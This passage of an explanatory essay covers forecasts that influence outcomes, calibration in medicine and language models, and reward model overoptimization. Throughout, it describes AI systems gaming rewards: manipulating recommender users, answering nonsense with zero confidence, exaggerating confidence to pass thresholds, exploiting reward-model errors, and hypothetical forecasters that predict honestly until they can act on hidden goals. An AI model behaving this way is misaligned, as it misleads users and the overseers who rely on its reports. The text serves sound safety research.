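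Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never used the trick. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The loss function stayed the same, but learners in large populations often gave the false forecast. Larger populations and more frequent copying both made this more common. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to use the trick, and copying then spreads it.

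The second test was a game that each learner played against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered the current round's reward by half a point and raised the next round's by one point. A learner that always cooperated averaged 0 per round, and one that always defected averaged −0.5. The designers set the learners to count only the current round's reward, so the learners should have defected. Ordinary learners did, but population-based training again often produced cooperation.

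It did so even when copying took place after every round, which is puzzling because each comparison then covered only one round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round and is now receiving the benefit, so selection favors it. They tested this explanation without a population, using Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. In three of five runs, the learner cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. It mostly repeated its last action, so its estimate for each action came largely from rounds that followed the same action. This made cooperation look about as good as defection, though nothing in the method rewarded looking ahead.

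This last result weakens the case for relying on short-sighted training, because a learner set to ignore the future may still behave as if it takes the future into account.

Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners among separate copies of the environment. If a learner sacrifices accuracy, the benefit then goes to a competitor, whichever learner comes next in that copy. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

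Swapping did not work well in a more realistic simulation. There, a small network predicted which type of article each user would click on, and its prediction determined the article at the top of the page. Seeing an article made the user more interested in that topic. Users became more likely to return if they liked the top article and less likely if they didn't. Krueger and colleagues had built the simulation so that the audience changed even with ordinary training, and they wanted to know whether population-based training would change it more.

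With population-based training, using 20 networks and copying every ten steps, accuracy rose faster, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and the users' interests changed more overall. Faster learning alone doesn't explain this, because among networks with more than 60 percent accuracy, population-based training was associated with larger changes at the same level of accuracy. Below 60 percent, it was associated with smaller changes. Only fairly good predictors seem to have benefited from changing their audience.

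The experiments used tiny networks in worlds with a deliberately planted shortcut, so they are weak evidence of how often a large model would find one. They are more useful as a warning that choosing among trained models can act as further training. A company that fits several forecasters by gradient descent, puts them all into use and keeps the one with the best record has added a selection step much like population-based training, though it may think of this as ordinary product testing.

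### Tracing the paths to the score

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams to spot such incentives before training. A diagram has one node for the system's decision, one for its score, and others for whatever else matters, with arrows from causes to effects. The system can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that thing to the score. For the river office, the announcement affects the spillway, the spillway affects the flood, and the flood affects the score, so the system can have an incentive to control the flood. If nobody acts on the forecast, there is no arrow from the announcement to the spillway, and the system has no such incentive.

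The formal definition involves changing one link at a time. Take a recommender system that shows posts to a user and earns a point for every click. Suppose the user's opinions developed as if the system had shown different posts, while the posts it actually showed stayed the same. If this would change the expected number of clicks under every optimal policy, the system has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. They prove that this incentive requires a chain of arrows, and that wherever there is a chain, some set of numbers consistent with the diagram produces the incentive.

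The requirement that the chain start at the decision fixes a flaw in an earlier definition. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that under that definition, a chess program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so.

In the recommender's diagram, posts affect the user's opinions and the opinions affect clicks, so the system may raise its score by changing those opinions. Everitt and colleagues note that an emotional user might be easier to predict. They propose scoring the system on the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, instead of on actual clicks. The score then no longer depends on the user's current opinions, even though posts can still change them.

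Suppose calm posts would get 30 clicks a week from a user. Angry posts would get 25 at first, but 45 once a few weeks of them had changed the user. A system scored on actual clicks does best in the long run by showing angry posts. A system scored by the model of the original user gets 30 points for calm posts and 25 for angry ones, so it shows calm ones.

The fix works only if the model describes the original user. If its training data came from people who had already spent weeks reading angry posts, it would predict 45 clicks, and the incentive would return even though the diagram showed no arrow for it. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. A fixed model also goes out of date when people change their minds for good reasons. And removing an incentive to change opinions doesn't stop the system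 from changing them by accident.

A diagram can't show how strong an incentive is, and whoever draws it must already know which arrows to include. It also describes the best possible policy, which training may not find. In the first of Krueger and colleagues' tests, the chain of arrows was the same with and without population-based training, but the learners behaved quite differently. So although a missing chain is evidence against an incentive, finding one doesn't show that training will produce a learner that acts on it.

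### Forecasters that training can't tell apart

A network trained only on historical data looks safest. Its forecasts could not have affected those outcomes, so its training diagram has no causal chain from forecast to outcome. Treutlein and Hudson expect that such a network may learn to match its forecasts to its beliefs and never learn to influence outcomes, because influencing them would bring no advantage in training. Hudson nevertheless includes this case among the four routes to steering.

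Both views are reasonable, because training on historical data can't distinguish a network that reports its probability estimate from one that reports whatever will get the best expected score. When reports can't influence the outcome, a proper score makes these the same report, so the two networks have the same loss on every training example. Their reports differ only in use, when Oesterheld and colleagues' result applies and the best-scoring report usually differs from the estimate. Dai makes a similar point about two networks that differ only when one of them could tamper with the machine.

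Training may still favor the honest network for other reasons. The score-seeking network needs extra machinery to work out how people will respond and to search over reports, and on historical data this machinery doesn't improve its score. Quintin Pope makes a related argument in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. According to a summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Yudkowsky worries that systems trained to predict things such as human preferences will look for ways to make prediction easier, while Pope thinks training doesn't optimize them for that kind of long-term accuracy. Pope's reply is strong for plain gradient descent on fixed data, but weaker when developers also select forecasters by how well they do in the world, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

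The "malign prior" argument is a more extreme version of the worry and doesn't depend on the score. In this argument, a forecaster combines many hypotheses, some of which predict well until an important decision depends on the forecast, then give a false answer that serves another purpose. Past accuracy can't distinguish these from hypotheses that would stay accurate, because both have been equally accurate so far.

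How much harm an impostor hypothesis does depends on its weight. Suppose an honest hypothesis gives a 30 percent chance of a flood, and an impostor that has matched it on every past weekend gives 0. Solomonoff induction, the idealized predictor mentioned earlier, initially gives each hypothesis a weight that halves with every extra bit in its program. If the impostor is the honest program plus ten bits that specify when to give a false forecast, its weight is about a thousandth of the honest one's, and the combined forecast is still 29.97 percent. If the impostor were somehow three bits shorter than the honest program, the combined forecast would fall to about 3 percent.

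An impostor made by adding a lie to an honest program is always longer than the honest program, so the argument needs another source of short impostors. Paul Christiano suggested one in 2016. A short program might describe a universe with simple laws in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings could work out that someone elsewhere is using Solomonoff induction to make important decisions, and could produce accurate predictions until they gained influence. The program wouldn't need to contain a model of our world, because the beings would work one out. The honest program needs bits to specify which observations in our universe it should predict. The beings could save some of these bits by concentrating on observations that important decisions depend on.

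One reply is that the beings would have to guess which of many possible users to target, and dividing their effort among those users would reduce the weight behind any one false prediction. Nobody has calculated whether these disadvantages outweigh the savings, so the argument establishes at most a possibility.

A more practical reply is that real computers are limited. Solomonoff induction considers programs however long they take to run, and simulating the history of a universe takes an enormous amount of computing. A neural network has a fixed amount of computing for each forecast and couldn't run such a program. This rules out manipulation by the beings, but not by a network that has learned some goal of its own and predicts honestly until it can act on that goal, which was Dai's original concern. Demski's argument about parasites doesn't help much here, because it relies on manipulators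 incurring a higher loss, and this network incurs no extra loss until the important decision arrives.

A third reply is that an impostor can do harm only by disagreeing with the honest hypotheses. A system that kept its leading hypotheses separate could refuse to answer when they disagreed and pass the question to a person. Each time someone then found the correct answer, the impostor would lose most of its weight. This works well in theory for a predictor with an explicit list of hypotheses, but a neural network has no such list. Developers could train several networks and compare their answers, though networks trained on the same data in the same way might share the same fault.

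### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI is the most ambitious attempt to build on the hope that a forecaster trained for accuracy won't steer. In the design described in 2025, one part of the system proposes theories that explain the data, and another answers questions by weighing those theories. The system should therefore give a probability that reflects all the plausible explanations instead of committing to one. LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded in 2025, is developing the idea.

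The design directly blocks two of Hudson's routes. In its training diagram, a forecast can't affect its score by changing the world, so neither trial and error in the world nor selection by results can reward influence. The proposal to ask about an imagined world in which the AI has no effect resembles John_Maxwell's request for forecasts that everyone ignores. Both have the drawback of leaving out the effects of publication.

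The other danger is that a network trained the right way still makes coordinated harmful errors. The 2026 proof assumes that such errors are rare before training and that training does not select for them. Pope's reply makes the second assumption plausible, and so does the extra machinery that coordinated errors would require. If the malign prior argument is right, the first assumption may be false, because dangerous hypotheses might be common, or at least simple, for reasons unrelated to reward. Measuring how often networks of the proposed kind give coordinated false answers would test these assumptions better than either argument does.

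Keeping training cut off from consequences may also be hard in practice. A forecaster trained once on a fixed dataset soon goes out of date. If its developers later add recent news, that news will include events that earlier forecasts influenced. Repeated updating can then move the forecasts toward a fixed point, good or bad, as it did at the bank. If the developers train several versions and release the one that served users best, they are again selecting by results. Neither step would look like a change to the objective, which would still be to predict the data accurately. The guarantee therefore has to cover everything the developers do to update and choose models, including decisions that people make outside the training code.

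## Calibrated probabilities in medicine and in language models

Calibration is measured over a set of cases. Suppose a hospital model estimates that each of 1,000 patients has a 20 percent risk of dying, and 200 of them die. The model is calibrated for those patients, even if 500 of them were old and had a 35 percent risk while the other 500 were young and had a 5 percent risk. A doctor who consults the model only about older patients will see far more deaths than it forecast. The forecasts fail because the doctor has applied them to a different set of cases from the one on which they were right, even though nobody has lied or tampered with anything.

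### What a decision needs from a forecast

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) ask in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* what kind of calibration a decision maker needs. Suppose a program assigns photographs of a certain kind of skin mark a 60 percent chance of showing a mole, 30 percent another harmless mark and 10 percent melanoma, a dangerous cancer. In fact 60 percent of these marks are moles, but 30 percent are melanomas and 10 percent are other harmless marks. The label the program rates most likely is correct as often as the program predicts, a property called confidence calibration. That is enough for someone who only has to choose between answering "mole" and "I don't know".

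It isn't enough for a doctor deciding whether to remove the mark. If leaving a melanoma does 10 units of harm and removing any mark does 2, the forecast implies an average harm of 1 from leaving the mark, so the doctor leaves it. The true average is 3, so the doctor should have removed it.

Zhao and colleagues define decision calibration to rule out this kind of surprise. Let p̂(X) be the forecast for a case X, let δ be a rule that turns a forecast into an action, and let ℓ(y, a) be the loss from taking action a when the outcome is y. The forecasts are decision calibrated for a family of losses if

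E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂(X)))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p̂(X)))]

for every loss in the family and every rule that would be optimal under some loss in the family. Here Y is the real outcome and Ŷ is an imaginary one drawn from the forecast. The decision maker can compute the left side before acting. The right side is the average loss that actually follows.

The equation guarantees that the loss the decision maker expects is the loss they get on average, and that they can't do better by switching to another rule from the family. The second guarantee follows from the first because the rule that looks best according to the forecasts has the lowest computed loss, and the computed losses for all the rules are correct. The optimizer's curse also disappears for these decisions, because the chosen action's estimated loss is right on average even though the decision maker chose it for having the lowest estimate.

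How much calibration is needed depends on the decisions. Zhao and colleagues prove that confidence calibration is equivalent to decision calibration for people who choose between naming a label and answering "I don't know". For predictions to serve every possible decision, outcomes must occur in the stated proportions among all cases that receive the same full list of probabilities. With many possible outcomes, there are far too many such lists to check. But most people choose among a few actions, and when the number of actions is limited to K, the data needed grows only polynomially with K and the number of outcomes.

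The method works because expected loss is linear in the probabilities, so a decision rule that chooses among K actions divides the possible forecasts into K regions with flat boundaries. The algorithm searches for the division whose regions have the largest average errors, shifts the forecasts in each region by that region's average error, and repeats. Each shift lowers the squared error, so the process ends after a limited number of rounds.

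Zhao and colleagues tried this on a network that sorted photographs of skin lesions into seven diagnoses with about 90 percent accuracy. In an example where a hospital decides whether to treat, the true loss was usually much greater than the forecasts implied, but after recalibration the two almost matched. The method helped less with 1,000 categories of everyday images, where it was also more prone to overfitting.

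The guarantee covers the average over a population, not any one patient, and applies only to decision rules that use the forecast alone. A doctor who consults the model only about older patients is also using their age, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The definition also assumes that the action doesn't affect the outcome. This assumption is reasonable for a diagnosis, since removing a mark doesn't change whether it was a melanoma. But many medical forecasts predict survival, which treatment is meant to change.

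### A better score and more deaths

Hospitals often judge a survival model by how well it separates patients who live from patients who die. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher survival forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5, and one that ranks every survivor above every patient who died scores 1.

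van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical clinic that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because of its side effects. The clinic builds a model that forecasts survival from how fast the tumor is growing, and keeps the therapy for patients with the best forecasts. Those are the patients with slow tumors. But fast tumors respond better to radiation, so the clinic withholds the therapy from the patients it would help.

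Suppose the clinic has 100 patients with slow tumors and 100 with fast tumors. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 80 percent of the slow-tumor patients and 60 percent of the fast-tumor patients survive six months, and the model forecasts exactly these figures. Of the 8,400 possible pairs of a survivor and a patient who died, the model ranks 3,200 correctly and 1,200 wrongly, and ties on 4,000, which gives it an AUC of about 0.62.

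The clinic then stops treating the fast tumors, and survival in that group falls from 60 to 40 percent. There are now 9,600 pairs. The model ranks 4,800 correctly and 800 wrongly, and the other 4,000 are ties. The AUC rises to about 0.71, so the model has improved by its usual measure even though twenty more patients have died.

A calibration check would reveal the change, because the model still forecasts 60 percent for a group in which only 40 percent survive. Many hospitals would then retrain the model on the new records. It would forecast 40 percent, which is correct as long as the clinic withholds treatment. This is a fixed point, and both the AUC and the calibration would look good from then on.

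van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a theorem about models that pass the calibration check both before and after doctors start using them. They consider patients who differ in one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth, and a hospital that previously treated everyone alike but now treats by forecast. If the model is calibrated at both times, then for each group either the treatment stayed the same or the treatment makes no difference to the outcome. The reason is simple. A calibrated forecast equals the group's survival rate, so if the same forecast was right both times, the rate didn't move.

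They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. That is correct in their setting but doesn't automatically extend to models with many inputs. If a treatment helps half the patients who share a forecast and harms the other half equally, withdrawing it leaves the group's survival rate unchanged. The model therefore stays calibrated, although some patients are much better off and others much worse. A forecast can also help a family prepare, even if it doesn't change treatment.

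In other situations, a falling AUC is a good sign. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital, so that staff can give them extra care. Suppose 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would normally return, and extra care reduces the number of high-risk patients who return to 15. The AUC falls from about 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' readmission rates are now closer together. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a model that had prevented 15 readmissions.

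A hospital therefore can't interpret a change in AUC without knowing whom it treated before, whom it treats now and whether the forecast event is good or bad. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUCs rose even without unusually large treatment effects, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. They criticize American and European regulators for planning to monitor mostly predictive performance. They prefer to test a model by giving it to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing how their patients fare with how other caregivers' patients fare. They also recommend models that forecast what would happen under each treatment. Building such models requires data from randomized trials, or records detailed enough to account for why doctors treated some patients and not others.

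### When the forecast can't be tested

The radiotherapy clinic is invented, but doctors who care for people in a coma after cardiac arrest face the same problem. Most of these patients who die in hospital die after doctors and families decide to limit or end life support, usually because they expect a poor recovery. The death then appears to confirm the forecast, even if the patient might have woken up.

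Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how often this happens. They studied 1,431 patients at one center who had died after life support was withdrawn, or who had died of organ failure or another arrest when doctors might have limited treatment. A small group drawn from 38 specialists reviewed each case and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. In 64 percent of cases, at least one specialist put the chance at 1 percent or more.

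That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the median estimate was below 1 percent and a case counted if just one of its three or four reviewers was optimistic. All the reviewers agreed on a chance of at least 1 percent in only 16 percent of cases, and in 14 percent at least one reviewer put it at 10 percent or more. The reviewers also knew that these patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic, and they had themselves learned from records with the same gap. Still, a model that treats all 1,431 deaths as unavoidable will somewhat underestimate the chances of similar patients.

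A better test follows patients whose doctors kept treating them. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients in eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after their hearts stopped and who stayed on life support for at least four weeks. A year later, 33 had recovered reasonably well. Single warning signs were sometimes wrong. Of the 29 patients who were tested in the first week and later recovered, 5 had lacked the eye reflexes that doctors check. But no patient with two or more bad signs within 14 days recovered well.

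This is reassuring about combining several tests, but with only 33 recoveries, a true false-alarm rate of nearly one in ten could still produce no false alarms. Goetze and colleagues also found that the 39 patients they had excluded because life support ended early had test results as bad as those of the patients who did poorly, or worse. This makes it less likely that many of the excluded patients would have recovered.

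Ending treatment can hide an error even when it doesn't cause a death. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes forecasts that change the outcome from those that change only how it happens. If a patient would have died anyway, withdrawing life support does no harm to that patient, but doctors can't tell from the death whether the forecast was right. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how this could keep a forecast in use after treatment has improved. Suppose a model gives certain transplant patients with failing lungs less than a 10 percent chance of survival, and a hospital therefore never connects them to a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. If the machines improve, the hospital won't find out that these patients could now survive.

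Even a fairly well-calibrated probability can cause harm once someone uses it to label a patient "high risk". *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* presents a model that predicts deaths among intensive care patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. Its probabilities matched actual death rates acceptably well, but at the threshold used in outside hospitals, nearly 70 percent of the patients classed as high risk survived. The paper warns against using that threshold to limit treatment. If doctors limited treatment anyway, many of these patients would die, and their deaths would make the threshold appear much more accurate.

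### Training a language model to state its confidence

Language models can also answer a question and give a probability that the answer is right. To train models to reason, developers often give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This doesn't penalize wrong guesses, and the resulting models tend to be overconfident.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for misplaced confidence. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

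c − (q − c)².

The penalty is the Brier score, the squared error used for the flood forecasts. The reward is almost 1 for a confident right answer, almost −1 for a confident wrong answer, and exactly 0 for a wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The gap was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy was only slightly lower, at 62.1 percent compared with 63.0 percent after ordinary training. When they trained on mathematics instead, the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost no loss of accuracy.

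The improvement carried over only partly to new kinds of questions. Across six other question sets, the model trained on the paragraph questions had a gap of 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 with no such training. That was much better, but someone relying on the stated numbers would still often be misled. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

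A model can look well calibrated on one set of questions even if its confidence barely changes with its accuracy. The ordinarily trained model stated a confidence of 85 to 100 percent on nearly everything. It looked well calibrated on one of the six sets, made up of common-sense questions, because it happened to get about 90 percent of them right. It would have been just as confident on a set where it was usually wrong.

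Most of the gain came from the new reward. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyze its own uncertainty lowered the gap only from 0.37 to 0.34. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained on the new reward to skip that analysis, the gap was still only 0.09.

### Why the choice of score matters

A language model chooses an answer and then states the probability that it is right, whereas the flood office couldn't choose which river to forecast. The model can therefore make its probability easier to get right by choosing an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a probability of zero. The levee expert similarly recommended the worse repair because its results were easier to predict.

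Suppose the model's answer has a chance p of being right and the model honestly states p. The Brier penalty then averages p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, and the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If the penalty is the logarithmic score instead, the expected reward is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

An answer that is certain to be wrong scores 0 if the model reports zero confidence in it. An honest attempt with a 30 percent chance of being correct scores about −0.31 on average, so the model scores higher by giving a nonsense answer and reporting zero confidence. The honest attempt scores higher only when its chance of being correct exceeds about 65 percent. Both scoring rules are proper, but they can favor different answers.

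Suppose a model receives a reward of λ for a right answer, minus a penalty S(q, c) that depends on its stated confidence q and on whether the answer is right (c = 1) or wrong (c = 0). Damani and colleagues prove that answers more likely to be right always score at least as well on average if S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) never exceeds λ, where p is the chance of being right. For the Brier penalty this difference is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so a reward of 1 is enough. For the logarithmic penalty it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so raising the reward reduces the problem but never removes it. With a reward of 5, a nonsense answer given with zero confidence still scores higher on average than an honest attempt whose chance of being right is below about 2 percent.

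In a toy task, Damani and colleagues had a model guess the next draw from one of five unknown options after seeing at most five draws. The Brier version was right 34 percent of the time. The logarithmic version learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy. The prompt had mentioned this possibility, which probably made it easy to find. On the paragraph questions, the logarithmic version didn't collapse. It reached 59.5 percent accuracy with a gap of 0.07, both slightly worse than the Brier version's results. The logarithmic version therefore does create a bad incentive, but training doesn't always lead the model to follow it.

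Even training on the Brier score can make a model's answers worse if correctness is no longer rewarded. When Damani and colleagues continued training a model on the Brier penalty alone, it ended up giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. They could prevent this by applying the penalty only to the part of the output that stated the confidence. That kept accuracy at 62.0 percent but gave weaker calibration than combining the penalty with a reward for correctness.

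### Letting confidence decide whether to answer

Stated confidence is most useful when it determines what happens next, such as whether a person sees the answer or a program passes the question to an expert. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use their own confidence to decide whether to answer. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and declining to answer earned 0. To maximize its expected score, a model with confidence q should answer only if q is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 50 percent for a penalty of 1 and about 99 percent for a penalty of 100.

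The ten models tested, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, almost never declined to answer, however large the penalty. Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, which is correct for an honest estimate. But because they kept answering as the penalty rose, they weren't acting on that confidence. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

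Wang and colleagues then took over the decision of whether to answer, applying the threshold to each model's stated confidence. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's penalty-adjusted score from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models improved but still scored below zero, the score a program would get by never answering. Much of the gain came from answering fewer questions, and the remaining answers were too often wrong because the models were overconfident.

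In all four models examined in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence helped predict which questions a model would decline, even after accounting for the probabilities the model gave to its possible answers. This seems to conflict with the previous result, but the two are compatible if models use confidence to choose which questions to skip without skipping more of them when mistakes have worse consequences. In that case, a developer can use the stated confidence but should set the threshold for answering outside the model. *I-CALM* (2026) similarly treats stated confidence as a practical signal rather than a faithful report of what the model believes.

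A confidence threshold can reward exaggeration if training scores only the answers that pass it. Suppose a system shows answers with a stated confidence of at least 80 percent and sends the rest to a person. During training, the model receives Damani and colleagues' reward for the answers shown and nothing for the others. If it has a 50 percent chance of being right and reports 50 percent, it receives nothing. If it reports 80 percent, it receives 0.96 when right and loses 0.64 when wrong, for an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.96 − 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating therefore increases its expected reward whenever its true chance of being right is between 40 and 80 percent. Scoring every answer during training, including those that a person would have handled, removes this incentive.

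In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) use a score that directly rewards a model's decision to answer or decline. For a threshold τ, a right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ and declining earns 0, so answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the chance of being right exceeds τ. They compared two ways of using this score with a 14-billion-parameter model. In one, they trained the model itself to answer or decline. In the other, they left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector on 8,000 of its answers to estimate which were right.

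Training the model itself did not consistently help. The selector did better than a simpler filter based on the original model's calibrated judgment of whether its answer was true. Averaged over thresholds of 65 and 85 percent, the system with the selector answered 30.9 percent of trivia questions instead of 20.2 percent, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 23.0 to 14.5 percent.

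Terven and colleagues then applied the same selector to a second set of questions without recalibrating it. It still beat the filter, but it scored worse than declining every question. Zhao and colleagues proved that confidence calibration is enough for choosing between answering and declining, but this holds only for questions like those used for the calibration. The trivia result also depended on the answering model staying fixed. If Terven and colleagues had trained that model to get answers past the selector, it could have learned to produce wrong answers that the selector rated highly.

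## Reward models that a policy is trained to please

Terven and colleagues kept their answering model fixed while a selector judged its answers. Developers of chat assistants usually keep the judge fixed instead and train the answering model, called the policy, to score highly. The judge is a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

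### From comparisons to a score

People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability. As Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) write it in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

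P = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If A scores one point more than B, the model gives a 73 percent probability that a person will choose A. The loss is −ln of the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose, so it is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. This is the logarithmic score with its sign flipped, which makes it a proper scoring rule. If people choose A three times out of four, the average loss is lowest when A scores ln 3, or about 1.1, points more than B.

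The developers then freeze the reward model and train the policy to maximize

average r − λ × KL.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from where it started. It is the average, over the trained policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its original one. An unchanged policy has a KL of zero. The number λ sets how heavily the developers penalize movement.

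This arrangement gives the reward model the protection that Demski wanted for the predictive layer, since the policy's rewards never alter the reward model. But training the policy makes high-scoring answers more common, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. The training therefore selects on the reward model's errors, possibly over millions of answers.

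### True quality rises, then falls

Measuring the damage directly would take a huge number of human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. They treated this "gold" model's score as an answer's true quality. They used the model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they optimized answers against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell, a pattern they call overoptimization.

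They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy as it is, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

In the first formula, α is the rate at which true quality improves at the start, and β determines how quickly further optimization reduces the gain. In the second, α is the gain at d = 1, and β again determines the decline, which the logarithm makes more gradual. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

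Suppose, for example, that α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, with quality measured in standard deviations. For best-of-n, KL equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Keeping the best of about 6 answers gives d = 1 and a gain of 0.6. The gain peaks at 0.8 when d = 2, which takes about 147 answers. The best of 22,000 gives d = 3 and a gain of 0.6, the same as the best of 6. With 24 million answers, d reaches 4 and the gain is zero. The proxy score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would miss the decline.

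The optimizer's curse explains part of this, but not the fall in true value. In the earlier example where the consumer halved every estimate, each extra point of estimated value still brought half a point of true value, so more optimization would never have lowered true value. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the reward model learns to favor length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after this stops helping.

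Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could take more optimization before quality fell. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached peak quality at almost the same KL, with about the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating from this similarity, because their policies weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

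### What later measurements added

The same curve appears in methods that train the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with about half the error of a simple quadratic in KL. The problem persists without a reward model because the policy still learns from a limited set of comparisons and can move toward outputs they don't cover. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), finds the pattern across alignment methods and model sizes. It adds that reward models with stronger reasoning aren't necessarily harder to exploit.

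Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but had no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL that the developers allow, the largest achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√min{log M, K}.

The best of N random draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about any others, so no method can do better than picking the best of those. A KL budget of K allows roughly as much selection as choosing the best of e^K answers, so it imposes a similar limit, and the lower of the two limits applies.

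Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied M, the number of comparisons, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the peak gold score. With noise-free labels, a linear fit in √log M explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in that score. Plain log M did almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that returns diminish very quickly. Over the tested range, √log M grows by a factor of only about 1.4.

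The rule also suggests that the KL budget K, which limits how far the policy can move, should grow with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of KL. With a smaller budget, developers forgo improvement that their data could support, and with a larger one they risk overoptimization. These results rely on a model used in place of people, and Aouad and colleagues list human preferences among the things left to test.

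### Why a high test score isn't enough

Developers usually check a reward model on pairs of answers it hasn't seen, and report how often it ranks them as people did. This test can miss the errors that matter most. Suppose about half of a policy's answers are good, worth 1, and about half are poor, worth 0. One answer in a thousand has a strange format and is also worth 0, but the reward model scores it 2. The reward model scores every other answer correctly.

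The reward model's mean squared error is 0.004. The strange format appears in only about 0.2 percent of random pairs, so the model ranks at least 99.8 percent of pairs correctly, and a test set of 1,000 pairs would contain about two with the strange format. But a policy that maximizes the score will give only answers in that format. The policy's true value falls from about 0.5 to 0, when the best achievable value is 1. Its regret, the shortfall from that best value, is therefore 1, the largest possible.

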